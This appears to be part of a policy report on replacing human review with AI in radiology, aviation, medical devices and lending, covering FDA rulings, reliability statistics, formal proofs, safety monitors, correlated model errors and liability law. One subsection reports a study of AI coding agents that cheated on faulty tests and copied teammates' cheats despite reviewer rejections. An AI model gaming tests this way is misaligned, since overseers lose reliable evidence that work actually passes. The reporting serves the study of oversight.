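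Harrison.ai, a company that sells radiology software, used this route in October 2025. Its petition covered software that alerts radiologists to urgent scans, marks possible abnormalities or helps with diagnosis. A company with clearance for one such product could have sold certain others without a new 510(k), though clearance for an alerting tool would not have counted towards a diagnostic one. The conditions included training for users and a plan to monitor the product after sale, according to Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*.

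The petition left the radiologist's role in place and cited it as a reason to remove FDA's review. When FDA considers an exemption, one factor is whether users would readily detect a change that affects safety before it causes harm. The petition argued that licensed radiologists would notice such changes by looking at the images.

FDA rejected this argument when it refused the petition on April 1, 2026. According to its letter, which Carey quotes and summarises in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, a radiologist may not know the patient's true condition until after the software has contributed to a misdiagnosis. In breast screening, a physician often can't tell without a biopsy whether the software has correctly flagged a cancer. FDA therefore did not accept the presence of a reader as proof that someone would catch the software's errors. The experiments on radiologists'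 reliance on AI support its position.

FDA also doubted that one clearance shows a company can develop the next product safely. Over several years, it had placed holds on all the submissions it eventually cleared under one product code, each time partly because of problems with performance tests or results. Many of these submissions came from companies that already had clearance for a similar product. The petition would also have let companies decide what monitoring their products needed, and FDA would have had no way to evaluate each plan. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reports that the agency considered the exemption against the public interest and beyond its legal powers.

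The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) had opposed the petition. It argued that AI can fail silently, by missing a finding or delaying a diagnosis, and that a model that works on mammograms may not work on lung scans. It wanted FDA to make change plans mandatory and to let radiologists report problems directly. When a department uses tools from several companies, each company may be unable to see how the tools affect one another.

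Harrison.ai's *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* says that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the US, and that American patients lack tools already in routine use elsewhere. The company takes the holds as a sign that FDA's evidence requirements don't suit software that looks for more than 100 findings at once. FDA suggested change plans, but the company replies that these leave the requirements unchanged.

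The hold figures can't settle this dispute because they don't show whether the extra questions exposed unsafe products, which would support FDA, or mainly produced paperwork, which would support Harrison.ai. The company has a commercial interest in faster clearance, but its complaint about cost deserves an answer because studies with many readers and many cases are expensive.

Harrison.ai supports a suggestion to rely mainly on tests of the software alone, partly because clinicians routinely check the software's recommendations. FDA had just refused to assume that these checks work. Tests of the software alone would be more useful to a company that wanted to remove the human reader.

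### Routes that don't wait for a new rule

Regulators can also set requirements for a single product. If an aircraft design has a novel feature that the airworthiness rules don't adequately cover, the FAA or EASA can issue special conditions, which are binding for that design. The FAA did this in 2007 for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries. In January 2013 it grounded the aircraft after two batteries failed within nine days. US investigators later found that Boeing had ruled out overheating spreading from one cell to the next without justifying this in its safety assessment, so the assessment lacked a warrant, as DO-178C does.

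Special conditions apply to the design, so they can't waive an operating rule such as the requirement for two pilots. An issue paper, like the one for Collins's cruise-altitude function, is even more limited because it doesn't change existing rules.

A regulatory sandbox lets companies test products with a regulator's help before the rules are settled. The AI Airlock, Britain's first for medical AI, ran its pilot from May 2024 to March 2025. MHRA chose five of 40 applicants, and four completed the pilot, according to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). The teams held workshops with experts, tested software on computers and tried some products in hospitals. In the hospital tests, staff didn't use the outputs to make decisions about patients, so the teams could study the software's errors without exposing patients to them.

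One project with Philips used a language model to generate 4,000 artificial radiology reports and another model to help judge their quality. MHRA concluded that using one model to judge another's output risked reinforcing the same errors instead of checking for them independently, and called for more research before it writes guidance. The code-review draft has the same problem.

Another project used 180 reports to monitor radiology software at two hospitals. It found a pattern of over-reliance on the software at one of them, with fatigue and time pressure among the causes. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* describes a later workshop's suggestion to detect over-reliance by tracking how often pathologists agree with AI. As with credit scores, frequent agreement alone wouldn't prove over-reliance.

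A sandbox could help to test the image clause before the government adopted it, though it can't authorise a hospital to ignore the radiation regulations. Radiologists would still read every image, while the software recorded which ones it would have cleared. The hospital could then count the serious findings in those images without any patient depending on the software.

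## What evidence could stand in for a human check?

One way to justify removing a human check is to count the software's errors. A hospital that tested image-reading software alongside its radiologists, for example, would have to decide how many images were enough to show that the software met a limit on missed findings. A developer might also prove mathematically that the software has certain properties, add a device that overrides it, or have a second AI check its work.

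### How many clean results are enough

Suppose the software misses a serious finding in a fraction p of the images it clears. The chance that n cleared images contain no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The hospital wants n to be large enough that a clean run would have only a 5% chance if the software were exactly at the limit:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. For a limit of one in 1,000, the hospital needs about 3,000 cleared images without a miss to be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit. Under the same rule, other claims require very different amounts of work.

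| Claim, with 95% confidence | Failure-free trials needed | What that means |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 serious error in 100 prescription renewals | 300 | Slightly more than the 250 that doctors reviewed per class in Utah |
| Fewer than 1 missed finding in 1,000 cleared images | 3,000 | 15 days for a hospital that clears 200 a day |
| Fewer than 1 death in 100 million miles of driving | 300 million miles | About five times the distance in Waymo's crash study |
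| Fewer than 1 failure in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years for one aircraft, or 34 years for 10,000 |

The trial can continue after one miss, but the hospital then needs about 4,740 images to support the same claim. It should choose the number of images and the permitted misses beforehand. If it can stop whenever the figures look good, bad software has more chances to pass by luck.

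A test that permits no misses also rejects a lot of good software. Software that misses one finding in 3,000 is three times better than required, but it has only a 37% chance of reading 3,000 images without a miss. A larger trial that allows a few misses is fairer to the developer and no easier for bad software to pass.

The calculation assumes that the test images resemble those the software will later process, and that someone can recognise every miss. If radiologists supply the reference answers, a tumour that they and the software both overlook will count as a success.

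### One failure in a billion hours

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* why nobody can test flight software to the standard in the last row. They consider a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A program that just met it would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear, and Butler and Finelli note that cost rarely allows more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant system.

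Developers probably cannot save enough time by fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Butler and Finelli's argument is weaker for software that makes few decisions. A flight control program might handle ten inputs a second, and another system one a day. If each test takes a tenth of a second, their formula gives a testing time of a million years for the flight program and 16 months for the slower system. Image-reading software is closer to the slower system, but checking each answer usually takes far longer than running the program.

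Other researchers also place the limit between these cases. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Ashmore worries that engineers who merely follow a standard will miss opportunities to reduce risk where they could have quantified reliability.

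The billion-hour problem also applies to human reviewers, because nobody has tested their effect on flight software to that standard. DO-178C doesn't require a measured failure rate, so a company that wants to replace a reviewer with a machine can instead compare how many faults each misses, which is easier. If people miss 10% of planted faults and the machine misses 5%, a trial with about 430 faults for each would detect the difference four times out of five. That result would support replacing the reviewer, but it wouldn't show that the finished aircraft is safe.

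### When the model or the patients change

Test results apply to one version of the software in one setting. When programmers fix a fault, they create a new version with no failure record, and the fix may have introduced another fault. The same is true of a retrained model. A hospital could run its 3,000 stored images through the new version in a few hours, but the result would be weak evidence if the developer had used those images to improve that version.

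Developers usually train a neural network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a much smaller one in the aircraft, which can subtly change its results. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA therefore expects a company that changes the aircraft's computing platform to work out which evidence it has to produce again, rather than assume the earlier approval still applies.

Evidence can also become outdated even if the software doesn't change. Suppose a program misses a serious finding in one in 2,000 scans from fixed X-ray machines and one in 100 from portable ones. If 5% of scans come from portable machines, it misses about one in 1,000 overall. If an epidemic raises that share to half, it misses about one in 190. The hospital would need separate results for each type of machine, with enough scans of each for the results to be useful.

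### Code coverage and neural networks

For conventional software, engineers also measure how much of the code their tests have run. Suppose a dosing routine converts the patient's weight only if the scales show pounds, and every test uses kilograms. A coverage tool will report that no test has run the conversion, and someone can add the missing test. Measuring coverage helps engineers find untested code, but even high coverage doesn't prove that the code is correct.

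This measure is not useful for a neural network. The network runs every input through the same multiplications and additions, and what it has learned is stored in the numbers it multiplies by. A single test can therefore produce 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. An engineer could test a lung-scan network on one healthy patient's scan and get a perfect coverage score without learning whether the network can find a tumour.

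Tests should be judged by how well they cover the situations the network will meet. The FAA has told companies to define requirements for the finished model, including how accurate it is, how confident they can be in that figure, how much a small change in the input alters the output, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. EASA also wants a limit on how much worse the model could do on new data than on the data used to develop it. Companies would typically support such a limit with both tests and mathematical theory. Unfamiliar cases remain a problem under either authority's approach, because a company can't sample from conditions it hasn't thought of.

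### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

A proof can cover every input, including those nobody thought to test. Before a computer can check a proof, someone has to write the statement and each step of the argument in a formal language. A program called a proof assistant then verifies that each step follows from the definitions, the accepted axioms and earlier results. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that writing proofs this way used to be laborious because the proof assistant Lean requires every step, including obvious ones that a human reader could fill in.

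Formal proof used to take too much work for most products. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that the core of an operating system called seL4 matched its specification, which took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. AI has since made some very large proofs much faster to write. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that Anthropic's Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines, when people had expected it to take years.

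Axiom Math then tackled the classification of finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. Many consider its proof the longest in mathematics, with about 15,000 pages written by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to produce a complete computer-checked version in 24 days. That version has 43.1 million lines, and someone reading 1,000 lines an hour full-time would need more than 20 years to finish it.

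Nobody needs to check each logical step of the Lean proof by hand, because Lean's small core program, the kernel, has already done so. A reader can concentrate on whether the final statement and its definitions match what mathematicians mean by them. The reader should also check which axioms the proof uses, because an agent could otherwise assume what it was supposed to prove. The kernel's check was stricter than earlier human review in at least one place. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports a problem in a published argument that they had to work around.

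Software companies have a harder job than mathematicians in one respect, because they have to write the statement to be proved themselves. A pump maker might prove that its program never delivers more than 50 millilitres an hour, but a program that never delivers anything would also satisfy that statement. If the company adds that the flow must match the prescription, it still has to define what happens when the bag runs out or the doctor changes the order halfway through. A nurse who knows how people use the pump may notice a missing case that no proof assistant could detect.

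As with DO-333 in avionics, someone still has to judge the specification, but they may only have to read two pages instead of 10,000 lines of code. Experiments in which a prover checks AI-written code suggest that this approach is becoming practical outside mathematics, although the reduction in review work for a famous theorem won't transfer directly to a product whose requirements change every month.

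Engineers can also prove some statements about neural networks. In 2017, Katz and colleagues studied 45 small networks that generate steering advice to keep a drone clear of other aircraft. They proved that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network's output is a sharp right turn. They also found an input for which one network broke a different rule. Each proof covers every combination of speeds and angles in the stated range, which no set of test flights could. Speeds and angles are easy to write as numbers, but nobody has a formula for what a tumour looks like, so the claim that a network finds every tumour can't be stated formally or proved.

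### Handing over to a simpler controller

If a company can't prove that a complex program always behaves safely, it may be able to limit the harm the program can do. ASTM F3269, a standard for aircraft systems with complex functions, describes one way to do this. The complex function controls the aircraft while a separate monitor continuously checks that the aircraft is within safe limits. If the aircraft is about to exceed them, a switch hands control to a simpler recovery function. The company then applies its most rigorous assurance to the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, which are small enough for engineers to verify thoroughly.

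Suppose, for example, that a neural network plans a delivery drone's route, and the drone must not cross an airport's boundary. The drone flies at 20 metres a second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. The monitor and switch may take half a second to react, which adds 10 metres, and the drone's measured position could be wrong by 5 metres. The monitor therefore has to hand control to the recovery function, which brakes and hovers, when the drone is 65 metres from the boundary and heading towards it.

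The monitor doesn't depend on how the network works or how it produced that route, so engineers could replace the network every week and keep the monitor. The safety argument depends instead on a few measurable quantities, and it fails if one of them is wrong. In a strong tailwind that halved the braking force, the drone would need 115 metres to stop and could end up 50 metres inside the airport. A 115-metre limit would solve this, but the drone would then stop unnecessarily on calm days, and a company that loses deliveries to false alarms will be tempted to loosen the limit.

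The US Air Force uses a similar arrangement to protect its pilots. Since 2014, some F-16 fighters have had a system that compares the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. Here the complex controller is the human pilot, who may have passed out under high acceleration, and the automated system is the backup.

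A monitor can also cause the accident it was meant to prevent. MCAS on the 737 MAX, though not a monitor of this kind, intervened automatically based on a wrong sensor reading. Designers therefore have to give a monitor trustworthy inputs and make sure that an unnecessary handover is safe.

For some systems, no handover is safe. If a pump's software requested an implausible dose, the pump could stop, and for many drugs a nurse would have time to sort out the problem. But if the drug is keeping a patient's blood pressure up, stopping it may be fatal within minutes. The recovery function might do better to continue at the last rate a clinician approved, but that rate could be wrong if the patient's condition has just changed.

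Medical diagnosis has a more basic problem, because a monitor that could tell whether a scan contained a tumour would have to do the same work as the software it was monitoring. A drone's monitor, by contrast, can measure the distance to a boundary without planning a route. A diagnostic monitor could still reject blurred images or scans from an unfamiliar machine and send them to a radiologist. The radiologist would then review only the scans the monitor flagged as unusual, so the software's confident mistakes on ordinary-looking scans would have to be caught in some other way.

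### Programs that fail together

A second AI could check any of these tasks without needing a formula or a safe fallback. This approach relies on the hope that two models will rarely make the same mistake. Engineers once had the same hope for human programmers, and proposed having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the majority output, so that the other versions would override a fault in one.

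Knight and Leveson tested the idea in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every version had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Twenty-three were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed.

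However, at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the number expected from independent failures at 127. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults the researchers found were in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. The shared faults always involved both universities, so they came from parts of the problem that are easy to get wrong rather than from bad habits learned from the same teachers.

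Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They used the original specification, agents from several companies and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs drew the wrong circle around three points, and using another company's agent or another language didn't reliably remove the mistake.

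Ron and colleagues still recommend voting. When they grouped the programs into every possible set of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. This average overstates the benefit of voting, because one terrible program accounted for more than half of the failures, and any two better programs could outvote it. At the 95th percentile, failures fell only from 429 to 419. Voting protects well against one bad program but very little against a mistake that most of the programs share.

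### What correlation does to a second check

Different language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models answered 84% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 91% correctly.

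Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how often two models will accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

Both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the value we would get if the two models' errors were independent, and the second is the amount added because they make similar mistakes. Suppose that, in 10,000 decisions, the first model is wrong 10% of the time and the second 5%.

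| Correlation | Both wrong | Share of the first model's errors that the second misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 115 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 246 | 25% |
| 0.69, the highest possible here | 500 | 50% |

The second model is right 95% of the time in every row, so its overall accuracy, like a human reviewer's, is a poor measure of its value as a checker.

Correlation matters even more as models improve. If each model errs once in 1,000 decisions, independent errors would coincide once in a million. With a correlation of 0.3, they coincide about once in 3,300. A safety argument that assumed independence would be wrong by a factor of 300, and the company might not find out for a long time. Butler and Finelli give a similar warning about flight software. Two programs might each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times more often than if their failures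 were independent. Engineers would probably not see a joint failure in 100 years of testing.

Real correlations seem to be in this range. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, and by a standard formula the nine votes carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation would not raise this above 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would almost certainly be right. Kohli chose sentences on which people often disagree, and the models were wrong about a third of the time, so the figures might differ for code review.

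Buying the second model from another company helps only a little. In Gorbett and colleagues' main comparison, which used the models' internal activity instead of their answers, pairing different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the models. A company may do better to choose the most accurate checker and then test it on the first model's actual mistakes, as the draft code-review clause would require.

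Some errors that models share can be detected even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. A model reviewing code could similarly be asked whether a routine meets its requirement and, separately, whether the routine violates it. This method won't detect wrong answers that are consistent with each other, and the better a model is at avoiding contradictions, the fewer of its errors the method will find.

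### When agents learn from each other's cheating

These calculations treat each model's error rate as fixed, but agents that work together can change one another's behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. Agents could report the fault or submit honest code that failed.

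Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, while 2% of the others did. A company that had tested only one agent would have badly underestimated how much a team of them would cheat.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Nearly every cheat was therefore labeled "rejected" in the team's record, yet 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that saw those cheats there went on to cheat. That figure is hard to interpret by itself, because in another experiment a third of agents cheated before any teammate had, after learning that code that passed the tests would be accepted. In a more direct comparison, agents saw the same cheat with different labels. Most still copied it when a note said that an audit had reversed its acceptance, though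 the note reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

The behaviour isn't universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, though Vaid notes that in someone else's study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a rival. The experiments covered only one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The results suggest that a company with AI reviewers could take simple precautions, such as hiding rejected work from other agents and giving each new task to a fresh agent. Most of the carry-over to a new problem disappeared when a fresh agent received only its predecessor's notes.

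### A different kind of checker

Two models share mistakes partly because they do the same job in similar ways. A checker that does a much simpler job may be easier to trust. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) analysed systems that pair a complex program with one simple enough that it might have no faults. Whether the simple program has a fault doesn't depend on the input, so an assessor can multiply the chance that the complex program fails by the chance that the simple one has a fault.

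Suppose the drone's network steers it toward the airport on one flight in 1,000. Adding a second network with the same error rate, whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the first's, would reduce crossings to about one in 3,300 flights. If engineers instead use the monitor and are 99% sure that it is perfect, crossings would occur on at most one flight in 100,000. The 99% is a judgement, and it has to cover everything the monitor relies on as well as its code. If both the network and the monitor use a map that shows the airport boundary in the wrong place, the network will steer the drone across the real boundary and the monitor will not stop it.

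## Who answers when no person made the decision?

A machine that misses fewer errors than the person it replaced will still miss some. If the pump maker's release approver overlooks a fault and a patient receives twice the right dose, investigators can ask the approver what they checked. But there may be nobody to ask if one AI agent wrote the dosing routine, another reviewed it and a pipeline released it.

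### What a signature does

A required approval signature serves three purposes. It records that someone judged the product acceptable. It exposes the signer to a sanction, such as a fine or the loss of a licence, if they were careless or dishonest. It can also give an injured person someone to claim compensation from.

Software can often provide a better record than a signature, because it can store exactly what it examined and which tests it ran. But nobody can usefully fine an AI model, and it has no money to pay for a patient's care.

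Compensation rarely depends on the signer, though. The patient would normally sue the manufacturer or the hospital, which is usually liable for its employees' mistakes and has insurance. The signer's penalty is harder to replace. Under EU law, for example, the Qualified Person who certifies a batch of medicine can be suspended. If software certified the batch, lawmakers would have to decide who should face a penalty instead.

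### Blame without control

A sanction can also fall on someone who could not have prevented the harm. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the person nearest to an automated system often takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. The term compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the person absorbs blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

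Elish's main aviation example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight computer stopped protecting the aircraft against a stall. One pilot raised the nose, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. The nose eventually rose so high that the computer treated the readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned, so the correct action seemed to cause the alarm.

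French investigators described a combination of causes, including the aircraft's feedback to the crew, training and the pilots' response, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft.

According to Elish, certification encourages this pattern. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that has officially failed. US regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, no matter how much of the flying the software does.

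The pilots did make the fatal mistake, and Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer. The article is about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, but a prosecution that ended after its publication followed a similar pattern. In 2018 an Uber test car, a Volvo, killed a pedestrian in Arizona after Uber's software misidentified her. The Volvo's own emergency braking was off because Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. The safety driver, who had been looking down, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

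Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses because of software faults. The operators couldn't see the malfunction, and by the time the press reported it, months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer.

### Does personal exposure make people careful?

Defenders of signatures can reply that people take more care when they must answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this in a simulated flight task. Participants who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying on automation. Carcello and Li (2013) found signs of better audits, along with higher fees, after Britain began requiring the partner in charge of an audit to sign in their own name.

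In both cases, people could act on their extra caution by checking another instrument or gathering more evidence. A benefits official with two minutes per case has little time to do either. Elish's argument is therefore compatible with the case for personal exposure, because a sanction is useful to the extent that the person controls what they answer for.

Liability can also bias judgement. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient rose from 56% when no AI was involved to 73% when AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had rejected the finding. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to report whatever the software flags, including its false alarms.

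Lawmakers and companies have found several ways to put responsibility elsewhere. Three cases help to compare them:

- Retinal-screening software clears a patient who has the disease and later loses their sight.
- A pump maker releases an AI-written routine that doubles a patient's dose.
- A lender's software refuses someone who would have repaid the loan.

### A company in the driver's place

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, an authorised company is responsible for how a self-driving car drives. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* explains that this "authorised self-driving entity" may be the manufacturer. The person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, isn't criminally liable for the way the car drives itself. They must still keep the car roadworthy and take over when it signals them to, as PACTS's *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024)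 explains.

The protection can continue after the handover. If the car leaves the user in a dangerous position, a user who then drives as well as anyone could reasonably expect of a careful and competent driver isn't guilty of an offence that results from what the car did earlier. The pilots Elish wrote about had no comparable protection from blame.

The Act divides the functions of a signature among different parties. The company faces the sanction, because the government may change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the car breaks even one traffic rule, according to Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act*. The injured person can claim from the car's insurer under an earlier law, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The authorisation provides part of the record, because it must specify how someone switches the system on and off and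 where it may operate, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

Most of this is still ahead. Carrilho reported in September 2026 that the government was aiming for full implementation in 2027.

A similar law would suit the retinal software. The developer would answer for the result, and clinic staff would answer for taking usable photographs. The law would add less in the pump case, because the manufacturer already answers to FDA for the whole device. In the loan case, the regulator could suspend the lender's software, but the applicant would still have no loan.

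### Europe's new liability for software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, applies to products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026. It explicitly counts software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

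The pump patient would have a strong claim. A court must presume a defect if the patient shows that an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the harm. Another party's mistake, such as a nurse's failure to notice the malfunction, doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient. The manufacturer can't avoid that liability by contract either. If an update introduced the fault while the manufacturer still controlled the software, it is still liable.

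The retinal patient would have more difficulty. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In its trial, the software missed 13% of patients with the disease, so one missed case may not prove a defect. The patient might instead show that a later version missed many more cases, or that it worked badly with the clinic's camera. Under the directive, courts can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if it refuses. A patient suing a doctor faces a similar problem, since a missed diagnosis isn't always negligent.

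The developer could also argue that, given the state of science, nobody could have discovered the flaw. This defence might help the maker of a neural network with an unexpected blind spot. Covington (2025), in an update from August 2026, lists nine countries that had chosen to keep the defence, including Germany. Finland's draft left it out.

Neither the refused applicant nor the subscribers whom the payments software charged twice would have a claim under the directive, which covers only injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in other cases, including discrimination. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Commission withdrew it in 2025 and that Socialist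 and Green members of the European Parliament want such rules back. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. But the Act doesn't itself entitle an injured person to compensation.

A directive also depends on national laws. In August 2026, *EU Product Liability Directive* (Reed Smith, 2026) counted three countries that had finished writing it into national law, twelve with drafts and five with no known progress. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany has since passed its law. Austria still had no government bill on December 4, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). If a country is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, but courts should interpret existing national law to fit the directive where they can.

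### Developers who accept liability

Some developers of medical AI have accepted liability without waiting for a new law. In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous diagnostic AI are best placed to manage liability for its mistakes and must accept it, for example by carrying medical liability insurance. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the retinal system, and two colleagues argued in 2020 that developers should accept liability for harm if the clinic uses the system properly and for its approved purpose. The company has said it does this. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance for its software, which renews prescriptions in Utah.

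This can give a developer a financial reason to reduce errors. At the rate in its trial, the retinal software would miss about 3,050 cases in every 100,000 examinations. If one in 1,000 missed cases led to a payment of $500,000, the payments would average about $15 per examination, and halving the misses would save more than $7 per examination. But the developer pays nothing for missed cases that patients never trace to the software, and someone who loses their sight years later may not make the connection.

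The promise is also worth only what the developer or its insurer can pay. Unlike a careless doctor, who harms only their own patients, a bad update could produce claims from every clinic at once, so an insurer would probably cap its total payments.

For the pump, an AI company could promise to reimburse the manufacturer for faults in code its model wrote, but it can't easily measure that risk because the harm depends on the manufacturer's requirements and tests. For the loan, a score supplier could accept liability for wrong refusals, but an applicant would struggle to prove that they would have repaid.

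### Executives who answer for the controls

The heads of listed companies and US brokers certify their firms' controls without approving each transaction or order. A hospital executive could similarly certify each year that radiologists had checked enough of the images software cleared and that its misses stayed within the limit. Elish's objection is weaker here because an executive can delay a release or hire more reviewers.

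British bank regulation shows how this can work for a faulty software release. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many then couldn't use their accounts. The bank paid customers £32.7 million in compensation, and regulators fined it £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that TSB's main supplier was ready. The fine was for how he supervised the supplier, not for failing to spot a fault in the code.

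Such a sanction normally applies only if the executive was careless or dishonest, so a single wrong diagnosis may not lead to one. The sanction may suit lending better, because a lender's executive can order a check on thousands of refusals that no individual applicant could see.

| | Wrong diagnosis | Faulty pump release | Refused loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised company, as in the British Act | Would suit it, with a new law | Adds little, since the manufacturer already answers | Sanctions the lender but doesn't help the applicant |
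| EU product liability | Pays if the patient can show a defect | Pays | Doesn't apply |
| Developer accepts liability | Pays for proper use while the money lasts | Could reimburse the manufacturer | Hard to prove the loss |
| Executive certifies controls | Sanctions poor monitoring, but pays nothing | Sanctions poor release controls, but pays nothing | Could expose a pattern of wrong refusals |

Lending is the weakest case, although the lender is already legally responsible for a refusal, whether a person or software made it. The applicant mainly needs an explanation and a new decision, so the right to human intervention matters more here than a transfer of liability.

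### The records needed to trace fault

When no person can explain a decision, investigators have to reconstruct it from records. In the pump case, different records could point to different parties.

| Record | What it might show |
|---|---|
| The requirements and who approved them | Nobody told the agents that some scales show pounds |
| The model versions, and the instructions and files they received | An agent worked from an old specification |
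| All tests and their results | Every test used kilograms |
| Who authorised the release, and on what evidence | A manager let dosing changes skip separate approval |
| What the pump displayed, received and delivered | A nurse typed 176 and the pump gave no warning |
| Complaints and the company's responses | The company knew about the fault for a month |

If a person did review the change, the company should also record what they saw, how long they had and whether they could stop the release. These details would show whether the reviewer was careless or had no realistic chance of catching the fault.

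For the diagnosis, investigators would need the original image and the exact software version to run the analysis again. For the loan, they would need the applicant's data, the score, the cut-off for approval and the results for similar applicants. A language model's explanation of its answer is a poor substitute for these records because it may be inaccurate. A company that uses a hosted model would need its supplier to keep old versions available.

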